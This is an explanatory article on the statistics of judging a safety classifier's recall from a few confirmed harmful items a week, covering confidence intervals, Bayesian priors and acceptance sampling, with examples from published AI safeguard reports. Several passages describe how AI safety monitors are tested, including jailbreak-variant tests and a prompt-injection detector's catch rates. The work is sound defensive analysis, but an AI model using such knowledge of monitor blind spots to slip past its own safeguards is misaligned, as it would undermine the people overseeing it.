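# Why a weekly recall figure is a poor trigger for rolling back a safety classifier, and what to use instead

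## What is a safety classifier's recall, and what does a rollback rule do with it?

A safety classifier is a program, today usually a machine-learning model, that checks an AI system's traffic for harmful content. A chatbot's operator runs it alongside the main model, where it checks whether a user's message, or the reply as the main model produces it, breaks a particular rule, such as a ban on help with malware. A new version of a classifier can be worse than the one it replaced, so operators want a way to notice this and return to the old version. They can watch recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, but an operator may know of only a few harmful items a week, and a percentage computed from so few items varies a lot by chance.

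*Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers that are versions of the company's Claude language model, prompted or fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to detect specific types of policy violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. When a classifier detects a violation, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether, and a user with a pattern of violations can lose their account. The classifiers process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and Anthropic has to limit both computing costs and enforcement against harmless content.

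OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes layered safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber risks. A fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the reply using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the activations, the numbers the network computes as it generates text. If the pattern of activations suggests harm, the system holds back the text until a separate check clears or blocks it.

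### From a score to a block

Most classifiers first give a text a score, typically a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for text that looks more harmful. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks messages that score above it. For example, the system would block a message that scores 0.62 if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7. The recall function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow also applies a threshold, counting predictions above it as positive and using 0.5 unless the programmer sets another value.

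Raising a text classifier's threshold usually increases precision (a smaller share of the items it flags are false alarms) and lowers recall, as IBM's *Category graph* shows. A recall figure therefore applies only to a specific classifier at a specific threshold. If a team changes either, the old figure no longer describes the system in use, and the team has to measure recall again.

### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

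A *positive* here is a harmful item, whether or not the classifier caught it. A *miss*, or false negative, is a positive that the classifier let through. The table shows one invented week on a service with two million messages, and we assume we know whether each message is harmful.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (positives) | 19 | 1 | 20 |
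| Benign | 381 | 1,999,599 | 1,999,980 |
| Total | 400 | 1,999,600 | 2,000,000 |

Three rates come out of these counts, and IBM's *Configuring quality evaluations* gives the standard formula for each.

- Recall is the positives caught divided by all positives: 19 / (19 + 1) = 95%. "True positive rate" is another name for it.
- Precision is the positives caught divided by everything the classifier blocked: 19 / (19 + 381) = 4.75%.
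- The false positive rate is the benign items blocked divided by all benign items: 381 / 1,999,980, about 0.019%, or one benign message in 5,250.

Precision was below 5% in the same week that the false positive rate was so small because benign messages outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a very low rate of mistakes on benign messages produces far more wrongly blocked messages than the 19 harmful ones caught. Recall uses only the top row of the table, so the two million benign messages don't affect it.

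### Why a busy service still has few positives

The rate of one positive in 100,000 messages is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the results automatically. It forecast that, per 100,000 conversation turns, about 8.6 would violate its harassment policy, 70 would contain disallowed sexual content, and 20 would contain disallowed responses on mental health. These are rates of unsafe replies by the model. The rate among requests screened by a classifier would be different, so the forecasts indicate an order of magnitude at best. OpenAI also warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours.

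The weekly count is small partly because harmful messages are rare and partly because a message is counted only after someone has found it and confirmed that it is harmful. The ones that the classifier let through are hard to find, so a team can easily have only 20 confirmed positives from a week of millions of messages.

The three rates therefore differ widely in reliability. To estimate the false positive rate in the table, a team can review the 400 blocked messages and divide the number of benign ones by a total of nearly two million. The recall estimate is based on only 20 items, and doubling the benign traffic would not add any.

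### True recall and the weekly figure

"Recall" means two things here, and most of the trouble with rollback rules comes from treating them as one. *True recall* is the probability that the classifier catches a positive drawn from current traffic. It depends on the classifier, its score threshold and the harmful requests people are currently sending, and nobody observes it directly. The *weekly recall figure* is the number of positives caught divided by the number confirmed in one week. It is an estimate of true recall, and it varies from week to week even when true recall stays the same, just as twenty tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly ten heads.

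The usual way to describe this variation is the binomial model. It treats each of the n confirmed positives as a separate trial which ends in a catch with probability p, the true recall, or in a miss with probability 1 − p. The probability of exactly k catches is then

P(k catches) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n items are the catches. Take n = 20 and p = 0.95. There are 20 ways to have 19 catches and one miss, one for each item that could be the miss, so the probability of 19 catches is 20 × 0.95^19 × 0.05, or 37.7%. The probability of 20 catches is 0.95^20, or 35.8%. A classifier whose true recall never moves from 95% will thus show a weekly figure of 95% in fewer than two weeks out of five. The same arithmetic works for other values of p, and true recalls well below 95% can also produce 19 catches out of 20.

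The model assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that catching or missing one positive doesn't change the chance of catching the next. Twenty rewordings of one request by the same user would fit this assumption poorly. The model also assumes that all trials share one catch probability, p. Positives can still differ greatly in difficulty, as long as each is drawn independently from the same mix and p is the average catch probability over that mix. The mix must not shift during the week.

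The formula is also valid only if the confirmed positives are a representative sample of all positives, with misses as likely to be found as catches, and the reviewers' verdicts are correct. If catches are easier to find than misses, p in the formula is higher than true recall.

### What a rollback is, and what sets one off

A *rollback* replaces the deployed classifier version with the previous one. The practice comes from ordinary software deployment. *Blue/Green Deployments*, part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, describes how it works in SageMaker, the AWS service for hosting machine-learning models. An update starts a second group of servers, the green fleet, with the new version, while the old version stays available on the blue fleet. Traffic moves to the green fleet all at once or in steps. The blue fleet stays in reserve for a waiting time called the baking period,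 and if an alarm goes off during that time, all traffic returns to the blue fleet.

AWS's *Using Amazon CloudWatch alarms*, which covers the monitoring service that SageMaker relies on, describes an alarm as comparing a metric with a threshold over a number of time periods and then performing one or more actions. If any of the chosen alarms trips during the monitoring period, SageMaker "initiates a complete rollback to the old endpoint", according to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*.

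AWS's sample alarms track errors and response times. One of them averages the new fleet's response time over five-minute periods and checks the two most recent averages against a threshold of 100 milliseconds. On a service with two million messages a week, each average covers about 1,000 messages, so random variation has little effect on it. Confirmed positives arrive far more slowly. At 20 a week, a team gets about one every eight hours, which is also the longest execution time AWS permits for such a deployment (28,800 seconds). A team that wants a week of recall data before it decides will have to arrange the rollback itself, outside SageMaker's built-in window. It can still use a CloudWatch alarm to cover the week, since AWS allows an evaluation period of up to seven days.

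Both sample alarms also treat missing data as "not breaching", so a period without data does not count against the new version. That setting is reasonable for response times, but in a recall alarm it would count a week in which reviewers confirmed no positives as healthy.

Monitoring products do set thresholds on recall, but a breach usually leads to something milder than a rollback. According to documentation last updated in June 2025, IBM sets the default lower limit for recall at 80% and triggers an alert when a measured quality metric falls below its threshold. Whoever receives the alert decides what to do. The 80% looks like a placeholder for the customer to replace, because IBM gives the same default to accuracy, precision and many other metrics, including the false positive rate, where a *lower* limit of 80% makes no sense.

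IBM's product lets users set a minimum sample size, below which it does not compute the metrics, so that small samples do not skew the results. An older IBM page, *Recall in Watson OpenScale quality metrics*, advises raising that minimum when recall varies erratically from one evaluation to the next. This is sound advice, but the minimum counts all labelled records, while recall depends on the number of positives among them. IBM's sample credit-risk model has a minimum of 50 records. A batch of 50 could meet that minimum with only two positives, and recall would then be 0%, 50% or 100%.

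AWS also has a recall monitor, SageMaker Model Monitor, which it closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 but still runs for existing ones. It can derive a minimum recall from a baseline dataset (0.571 in AWS's example) and report anything lower as a violation. It can also send recall to CloudWatch, where a user can attach an alarm. AWS's *Model quality metrics and Amazon CloudWatch monitoring* gives sample output for four records, only one of them a positive. The model caught it, so recall is 1.0. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the recall figure would vary, is given as "NaN" ("not a number") because Model Monitor computes it only when there are at least 200 samples. An alarm that compares recall with a fixed threshold would treat this 1.0 exactly like a 1.0 from a thousand positives.

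### The running example

Suppose a team has replaced version A of its safety classifier with version B. In pre-launch tests, version B had a recall of 95%, taken here as its validated level. Each week, reviewers confirm about 20 harmful requests and check whether version B caught each one. The team's *floor*, the lowest true recall it will tolerate, is 90%. Its rule is to roll back to version A if weekly recall falls below 90%.

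The pre-launch figure is realistic. For the monitors around GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. It deliberately built a hard test set from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases in production traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to identify, and synthetic examples, so recall on live traffic could be higher or lower. The figures also depend on what counts as a catch. In biology, recall was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's output, both below the overall 94.8%, presumably because a flag on either side counts in the overall figure. In the running example, an item is a single request, and a catch means the classifier blocked it.

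In the four-part form, the team's metric is the weekly recall figure, the threshold is 90%, the window is one week, and the action is to return to version A. The 90% floor is a limit on true recall, which the team cannot observe. The rule applies the same 90% to the weekly figure, with no minimum number of positives and no allowance for chance.

With 20 positives, the weekly figure can only move in steps of five percentage points. If version B misses two, its recall is exactly 90% and it stays in service, but a third miss lowers recall to 85% and version B is rolled back. In a week with 19 confirmed positives, two misses are enough for a rollback because they put recall at 89.5%.

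## What do 19 catches out of 20 say about true recall?

Suppose reviewers confirm 20 harmful requests in version B's first week, and version B blocked 19 of them. The weekly figure is 95%, the same as in the pre-launch tests, so the team's rule keeps version B in service. But a classifier with a true recall of 90% would block at least 19 of 20 about two times in five, and one with a true recall of 80% would do so about one time in 14. The various methods for computing the range of true recalls that fits this result give similar answers here, except for the one most textbooks teach.

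### The exact interval

The most direct method is to try out values of true recall and discard those that make the observed result too unlikely. A week with 19 or more catches has either one miss or none, so for a true recall of p its probability is

P(19 or more catches) = 20 × p^19 × (1 − p) + p^20

| True recall | Probability of 19 or more catches out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% |
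| 85% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 6.9% |
| 75% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 0.8% |

A 95% interval conventionally excludes low values of true recall, p, that would produce 19 or more catches less than 2.5% of the time. This puts the lower limit at 75.1%. The interval also excludes high values of p that would produce 19 or fewer catches less than 2.5% of the time. The probability of 19 or fewer catches is 1 − p^20, since the only better result is 20, and it equals 2.5% when p is 0.975^(1/20), so the upper limit is 99.9%.

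The range from 75.1% to 99.9% is the Clopper-Pearson interval, also called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Its 95% is the confidence level, not a recall figure. If a team computed such an interval every week while true recall stayed fixed, at least 95% of the intervals would contain true recall. This is weaker than saying that true recall has a 95% probability of lying between 75.1% and 99.9% this week, a claim that requires the Bayesian method described below.

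An operator who only worries that recall is too low can put the whole 5% error allowance on the low side. The cut-off in the equation then rises from 2.5% to 5%, and the solution is 78.4%, the one-sided 95% lower bound. This is higher than 75.1% because none of the permitted error is now reserved for the upper end. With either bound, the 90% floor is well inside the interval.

### Two formulas, one of them bad

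The textbook formula is the Wald interval. It takes the observed share p̂ (here 0.95) and adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard deviations:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 19 catches out of 20, this formula gives 95% ± 9.6 points, or about 85% to 105%. Recall can't exceed 100%, but capping the interval there would not fix the more serious error, which is that the lower limit is about ten points too high.

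The Wilson interval starts from the same normal approximation but uses it more carefully. The Wald formula computes the standard deviation once, from the observed share. Wilson's method computes it afresh for each candidate value of p and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard deviations from the observed share. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with x for the number of catches and z = 1.96, gives

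(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For 19 catches out of 20, the limits are 76.4% and 99.1%. The centre of the interval is 87.7%, below the observed 95%, because the first term in effect adds about two catches and two misses to the observed counts.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often each kind of interval contains the true value, which is called its coverage. The Wald interval did badly, and not only in small samples. With 100 trials, a nominal 95% Wald interval has 95.2% coverage if the true share is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. The same holds for recalls of 89.4% and 89.3%, since the formula treats catches and misses alike. Coverage jumps like this because the number of catches is a whole number, so a tiny change in the true share can put it outside the interval that one possible count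 produces. With 20 trials, a nominal 99% Wald interval has less than 99% coverage at every true share, and its average coverage is 88.3%.

Textbooks add warnings, such as requiring at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Twenty positives at 95% recall produce only one expected miss, so the running example fails that test. A team that waited for 100 positives would pass it, but Brown and colleagues show that even under this condition, the worst-case coverage in large samples is only about 87%.

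The same calculation for the running example, with 20 positives and a true recall of 95%, gives the following.

| Method | Interval for 19 of 20 | Share of weeks in which the interval contains a true recall of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 85.4% to 104.6% | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 92.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 98.4% |

Most of the Wald interval's failures come from weeks when version B catches all 20. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true recall of 95%. At this recall, version B catches all 20 in 35.8% of weeks.

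For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its actual coverage can be far above the stated level, which makes it wider than necessary. But its coverage never falls below the stated level, while Wilson's can when recall is very high. If true recall is just above 99.1%, for example, the Wilson interval contains it only when all 20 are caught, and coverage drops to 84%. For a safety decision, guaranteed coverage seems worth a slightly wider interval, but the choice matters little here because the two lower limits differ by about one percentage point.

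### How probable is it that recall is below the floor?

The team would probably prefer a direct answer to this question to a range. Bayesian inference can give one because it assigns probabilities to the possible values of true recall, whereas a confidence interval treats true recall as a fixed number. But Bayesian inference requires a *prior*, a probability distribution for true recall that expresses what the team believed before seeing the week's data.

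The convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and after some catches and misses the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is Beta(a + catches, b + misses). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all recalls between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After 19 catches and one miss it becomes Beta(20, 2), with a mean of 90.9%. The posterior probability that true recall is below 90% is

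21 × 0.9^20 × 0.1 + 0.9^21 = 36%

(The sum also equals the binomial probability of 20 or more catches in 21 trials at p = 0.9, by an identity that links the two distributions.) So after a week when the dashboard showed 95%, the probability that version B is below the floor is more than one in three.

That number depends on the prior as well as the data. Before any requests are checked, a uniform prior puts a 90% probability on recall being below 90%, which is pessimistic for a classifier that has just passed its tests. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 100%, and with it the probability that recall is below 90% after 19 catches out of 20 is about 24%. Statisticians disagree about which default is better. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to testing devices such as radiation detectors, prefers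 the uniform prior for detection rates because the Jeffreys prior gives "undue weight" to the extremes. Brown and colleagues favour the Jeffreys prior because its intervals have good coverage. For 19 of 20, the 95% intervals are 76.2% to 98.8% with the uniform prior and 78.9% to 99.5% with the Jeffreys prior, so the choice again has little effect on the range.

Lu regards default priors as a last resort and encourages building a prior from substantial knowledge or experience where possible. The team can use its pre-launch tests for this. Suppose version B caught 190 of 200 positives in those tests. Adding these results to the uniform prior gives Beta(191, 11), and adding the week's 19 catches out of 20 gives Beta(210, 12). The probability that recall is below the floor is then 0.5%, down from 36% with the uniform prior.

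This prior looks less helpful after a bad week than after a good one. The table compares three priors after 19 catches out of 20 and after 15.

| Prior | Probability that recall is below 90% after 19 of 20 | After 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36% | 99% |
| Pre-launch tests at one-tenth weight | 21% | 89% |
| Pre-launch tests at full weight | 0.5% | 6% |

With the full-weight prior, the probability that something is wrong is only 6% after a week in which version B missed a quarter of the harmful requests. If every week were like that, the probability would not exceed 50% until the fourth week. Lu warns against a prior that overwhelms the data, and this one is equivalent to adding ten weeks of good results before launch.

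The full-weight prior is reasonable only if version B catches test positives and live positives with the same probability. Live requests can differ from the test set on launch day, and attackers may change their wording later. A team monitors recall because it fears such differences, so a prior that assumes there are none is unsafe for deciding on a rollback. Giving the tests a tenth of their weight (the middle row) is a compromise that still uses the pre-launch evidence but lets a bad week outweigh it. There is no formula for the right weight, so a team that reduces the tests' weight should choose the amount before seeing the weekly results and check how much the answer changes under other weights.

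### A perfect week

If version B catches all 20, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the true recall p at which catching all 20 has a 5% probability, so p^20 = 0.05 and p = 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%. Even a perfect week therefore leaves the lower bound below the 90% floor.

The *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. After n trials with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. If q is the miss rate, the equation is (1 − q)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. With 20 positives, the upper bound on the miss rate is 15% and the lower bound on recall is 85%, one point below the exact value.

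The rule accounts only for chance. It applies to positives like the ones tested, and a perfect score on one kind of request is no evidence about another. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### More positives, not more traffic

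The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of confirmed positives grows, if the observed share stays at 95%. The second column shows how long the team in the running example would need to collect that many positives.

| Confirmed positives | Time at 20 a week | Caught | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 week | 19 | 75.1% to 99.9% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
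| 100 | 5 weeks | 95 | 88.7% to 98.4% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 200 | 10 weeks | 190 | 91.0% to 97.6% | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 weeks | 950 | 93.5% to 96.3% | 93.5% to 96.2% |

After five weeks the lower limit is still below the floor. The interval narrows slowly because the standard deviation of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many positives. Pooling weeks also assumes that true recall stayed the same, which becomes less plausible as the weeks go by. The third row also applies to the invented pre-launch test with 190 catches out of 200. The validated level of 95% is an estimate too, and a true recall of 92% on the test distribution would be compatible with it.

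None of these formulas include traffic volume, because benign messages add nothing to a recall estimate. The interval would be just as wide if the 20 harmful requests the reviewers found were the only ones that week, because true recall also covers future harmful requests, and 20 past ones are limited evidence about those.

OpenAI applies this logic in its GPT-5.6 system card, though to a different quantity. It wanted to know how accurate its forecasts of disallowed content are, so it simulated the deployment of GPT-5.5, a model already in use, and compared the simulated rate in each category with the real one. It then plotted the ratio of the two rates, on a logarithmic scale, against an "effective positive count":

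k_eff = 1 / (1/k_prod + 1/k_sim)

k_prod and k_sim are the numbers of violations found in production and in the simulation. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio has a variance of about 1/((ln 2)² × k_eff), which depends on these counts and not on the number of conversations. If the two underlying rates were equal, the observed ratio would fall within a factor of exp(1.645/√k_eff) of 1 about 90% of the time.

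With 20 violations on each side, k_eff is 10 and the factor is 1.68, so one rate could be two-thirds higher than the other and still be within the noise. If the simulation had 20,000 violations and production still had 20, k_eff would be just under 20 and the factor would be 1.44. The thousandfold increase helps only modestly because the smaller count limits the precision. In OpenAI's check, the median error was a factor of 1.2, with higher errors mostly in the rarer categories, and the company judged this mostly consistent with noise.

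OpenAI also had to decide which forecast changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol were real. It used Fisher's exact test, which uses the counts for both models to calculate the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if their underlying rates were equal. OpenAI treated a change as significant if that probability was below 0.1, and it did not correct for testing several categories. The two significant changes were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health responses.

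A test at the 0.1 level has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Ten independent tests, each with exactly that chance, would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of producing at least one false alarm. This is tolerable for a list of changes that someone will look into, as in OpenAI's card, which states that it does not correct for multiple comparisons. It would be a poor standard for an automatic rollback, especially for a team that tracks recall separately for many categories of harm.

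### How published recall figures deal with this

Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in documents that an AI system will later retrieve and read. The detector labels each case safe, suspicious or malicious. It recognised 99.4% of the 311 malicious test cases, with a Wilson interval of 97.7% to 99.8%. The test set had only six suspicious cases, and the detector labelled one of them correctly, a recall of 16.7% with an interval of 3.0% to 56.4%. Rai calls this recall figure too noisy to trust.

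The detector may fail on borderline cases, but six cases are too few to establish that. Without the class size and the interval, a reader would have taken 16.7% as proof. The detector labelled four of the five misses malicious, the more severe class, so if any warning counted as a catch, the score would be five out of six (Wilson interval 44% to 97%).

Rai's paper also shows that an interval for recall applies only to the kind of attacks sampled. The detector's interval was 97.7% to 99.8% on cases from the same synthetic generator as its training data. Rai also tested it on 300 attacks from an outside benchmark, in which the planted documents contain false facts and no instructions, and it caught 0.7% of them. Rai argues, fairly, that such attacks are outside the detector's purpose, but no one could have predicted the near-zero result from the interval alone.

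OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card (July 2026) and Anthropic's report on its safeguards (May 2025) are less informative on this point. Two documents are too few to establish what the industry does, but both concern classifiers that guard against severe harm.

In the safeguards chapter of its card, OpenAI reports the recall of its monitors, including 94.8% for biology, without counts or intervals. It also reports an "early 93.5% recall" on key prompts from red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) who attempted a new set of biological tasks, also without a count. The smallest sample that could produce 94.8% after rounding is 55 catches out of 58, for which the exact interval is 86% to 99%. For 948 out of 1,000, it would be 93% to 96%. OpenAI's test set was presumably much larger than 58, but a reader who wants to use 94.8% as a baseline for monitoring would have to guess its size.

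Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its automated tests before release include these results:

- The classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of items from two public question sets, WMDP and VCT. Anthropic did not expect 100% here, because these sets leave out the most hazardous questions.
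- They blocked 100% of items from an internal trial.
- On attacks collected in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, an earlier version scored 93.1% and the release candidate 98.3%.
- They blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks, tricks for getting around safeguards, to 25 biology questions.

None of these figures has a confidence interval, and only the last has a count. Under the rule of three, the 100% would have a lower bound of 86% if the internal trial had 20 items and 99% if it had 300. The rise from 93.1% to 98.3% is also hard to judge without knowing how many attacks were in the set.

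The 10,000 examples may not be independent trials, because they are variations on only 25 questions, about 400 for each. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per question and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same question. With m = 400 and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 examples would provide about as much information as 245 independent ones. Anthropic doesn't report the correlation, so the effective sample size could be much higher or lower. The same correction applies to a weekly sample that contains several rewordings of one request.

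## How often does a weekly threshold give the wrong answer?

With 20 positives, the team's rule keeps version B in service if it catches at least 18 and otherwise rolls it back. Before using the rule, the team can use the binomial model to calculate how often it will be wrong for any true recall. If true recall is still 95%, version B fails about one week in 13. If true recall has dropped to 85%, five points below the floor, version B still passes two weeks in five.

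### The rule as a test

Version B passes with no misses, one miss or two. For a true recall of p, the probability of this is

P(pass) = p^20 + 20 × p^19 × (1 − p) + 190 × p^18 × (1 − p)²

where 190 is the number of ways to choose two misses from 20 items. Different values of p give the following.

| True recall | Version B stays in service | The rule fires |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 67.7% | 32.3% |
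| 88% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| 85% | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| 80% | 20.6% | 79.4% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The last column is the rule's *operating characteristic*, the probability that it fires as a function of true recall. An ideal rule would always fire below 90% and never fire at or above it. This rule's probability of firing doesn't jump at that floor, and at 88%, where the team wants a rollback, version B is more likely to stay deployed than to be rolled back.

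Curves like this come from acceptance sampling in factories, where a buyer or a later department inspects a sample from a batch of parts, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the lot according to the number of defects. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, set out the method that the Bell telephone companies had been using since the 1920s and define two risks. The *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a lot whose defect rate is the highest the consumer will tolerate. The *producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting a lot made at the process's usual quality. In the running example, the producer's risk is the 7.5% chance of a false rollback. If the team regards 85% recall as the level it must not let through, the consumer's risk is 40%.

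Dodge and Romig give an example with lots of 1,000 pieces, a usual defect rate of 0.45% and a tolerance limit of 3%. They fixed the consumer's risk at 10% and compared several plans. The producer's risk was 28.7% with a sample of 75 pieces and no defects allowed, but 4.2% with a sample of 170 pieces and two defects allowed. The larger sample lowered the producer's risk without raising the consumer's risk, which changing the cut-off alone cannot do.

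A false rejection was also less of a problem for the inspectors than a false rollback is for the team. When a lot failed, the inspectors checked every remaining piece, so a mistaken rejection meant some extra work, but they found any defects. A rollback does not include that check, and swapping the versions does not show whether version B was at fault.

Dodge and Romig stress that the number of defects in the sample is used to decide what happens to the lot, not to "estimate" its quality, and they judge the procedure by its results over many repetitions. The weekly recall figure is used for both purposes. People read it on a dashboard as an estimate, and the rollback rule uses it to make a decision. For that decision, the rule's error rates matter more than the figure's accuracy in any one week.

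Bell's engineers called their graphs "probability of acceptance curves". According to *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, the present name came from Colonel H. H. Zornig, director of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories at Aberdeen Proving Ground, just before the Second World War. Statisticians later adopted it for tests of all kinds. Some regulators publish the curves with their rules. For example, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile gives one for each sampling plan it lists. A team could publish a curve for its rollback rule too, since the table above takes one line of code to produce.

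### A year of weekly decisions

This team decides whether to roll back 52 times a year. If true recall stays at 95% throughout and the weeks are independent, a 7.55% chance of error each week gives an expected 52 × 0.0755, or 3.9, false rollbacks a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9245^52, or 98%.

The figure of 3.9 applies only if the team puts version B back into service after each false rollback. If it doesn't, the time to the first false rollback matters more. Quality engineers call the average number of points up to a signal the *average run length*, as *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) explains. For independent points, it is 1 divided by the probability of a signal at each point, which here gives 13 weeks. A classifier with no fault is more likely than not to be out of service by the end of week nine.

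Shewhart control charts, the usual factory standard for monitoring a process, are much stricter. They raise an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. If the process is stable and the measurements are normally distributed, each point has a 0.27% chance of triggering a false alarm. That is one false alarm every 370 points or so on average, or about every seven years with one point a week. The team's rule gives false alarms 28 times as often.

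When true recall falls to 85%, the weekly rule often misses the drop, but usually not for long. Version B has a 40% chance of passing one week, 16% of passing two in a row and 7% of passing three in a row, so the average wait for a rollback is 1.7 weeks. But a rule applied every week eventually triggers a rollback whatever the true recall is, so a rollback is weak evidence that recall has dropped. Suppose true recall is 85% in one week out of 20 and 95% in the rest. The rule then triggers correctly in 0.05 × 59.5% = 3.0% of all weeks and falsely in 0.95 × 7.5% = 7.2%, so about seven rollbacks in ten would be mistakes.

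*Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, defines precision as the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event, and warns that simple thresholds on short windows have low precision. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a reliability target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. An alert that fires whenever the last ten minutes miss that target could go off 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its target for the month.

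### Moving the cut-off

A team that has had several false rollbacks will want to lower the cut-off. The results below are for a count fixed at 20.

| Catches needed to stay in service | False rollbacks per week at 95% | Expected per year | Stays in service at 85% | Stays in service at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 26.4% | 13.7 | 17.6% | 6.9% |
| 18 | 7.5% | 3.9 | 40.5% | 20.6% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 0.8 | 64.8% | 41.1% |
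| 16 | 0.3% | 0.1 | 83.0% | 63.0% |

Each step down in the threshold cuts false rollbacks by a factor of 3.5 to 6, but makes it more likely that a degraded classifier stays in place. No threshold in the table keeps both errors rare. With a threshold of 17, the team would have fewer than one false rollback a year, but a classifier with 85% recall would pass in about two weeks out of three.

Lu arrives at the same cut-off of 17 differently, by asking how few detections out of 20 would contradict a required detection rate of 95%. A device that meets the requirement fails the test only 1.6% of the time. But Lu points out that devices below the requirement often pass too. Those with a detection rate of 90% pass 87% of the time, and those with a rate of 80% pass 41% of the time.

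Requiring a perfect week doesn't help either. *Acceptance Sampling* notes that people who design sampling plans without statistics often allow no defects, "under the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect". If the team required 20 catches out of 20, version B would fail almost two weeks in three at its validated recall, while a classifier with recall exactly at the floor would still pass one week in eight.

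The only way to reduce both errors is to base each decision on more positives. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes how to calculate the number needed. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate at each of two recall levels, then solves two binomial equations for the sample size and the number of misses to allow. Suppose the team wants at most a 5% chance of rolling back a classifier whose true recall is 95%, and at most a 10% chance of keeping one whose true recall is 85%. The smallest plan that meets both conditions uses 77 positives and allows seven misses. At 20 positives a week, each decision would need nearly four weeks of data. If the second condition applied to a classifier with 90% recall instead of 85%, the plan would need more than 200 positives.

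The 5% and 10% risks are conventions. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, objects to plans that fix the two risks in advance without considering lot size and the other parameters of the problem. The same objection applies to classifiers, because an operator whose old version is nearly as good as the new one can tolerate more false rollbacks than one whose old version has a serious flaw.

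### When the weekly count changes

So far we have assumed exactly 20 positives every week. In practice the number varies, and because the number of misses allowed must be a whole number, the same percentage threshold is stricter in some weeks than in others.

| Confirmed positives | Misses that trigger a rollback | False rollback at 95% | Stays in service at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22.6% | 44.4% |
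| 9 | 1 | 37.0% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.6% | 54.4% |
| 19 | 2 | 24.5% | 19.8% |
| 20 | 3 | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| 29 | 3 | 17.5% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 4 | 6.1% | 32.2% |

With nine positives, one miss lowers weekly recall to 88.9% and triggers a rollback. If there is a tenth positive and version B catches it, recall is exactly 90% and version B stays. The change from 20 positives to 19 is just as arbitrary, and it more than triples the false rollback rate. Google describes the same problem in low-traffic services, where one failure among ten requests in an hour gives an hourly error rate of 10%.

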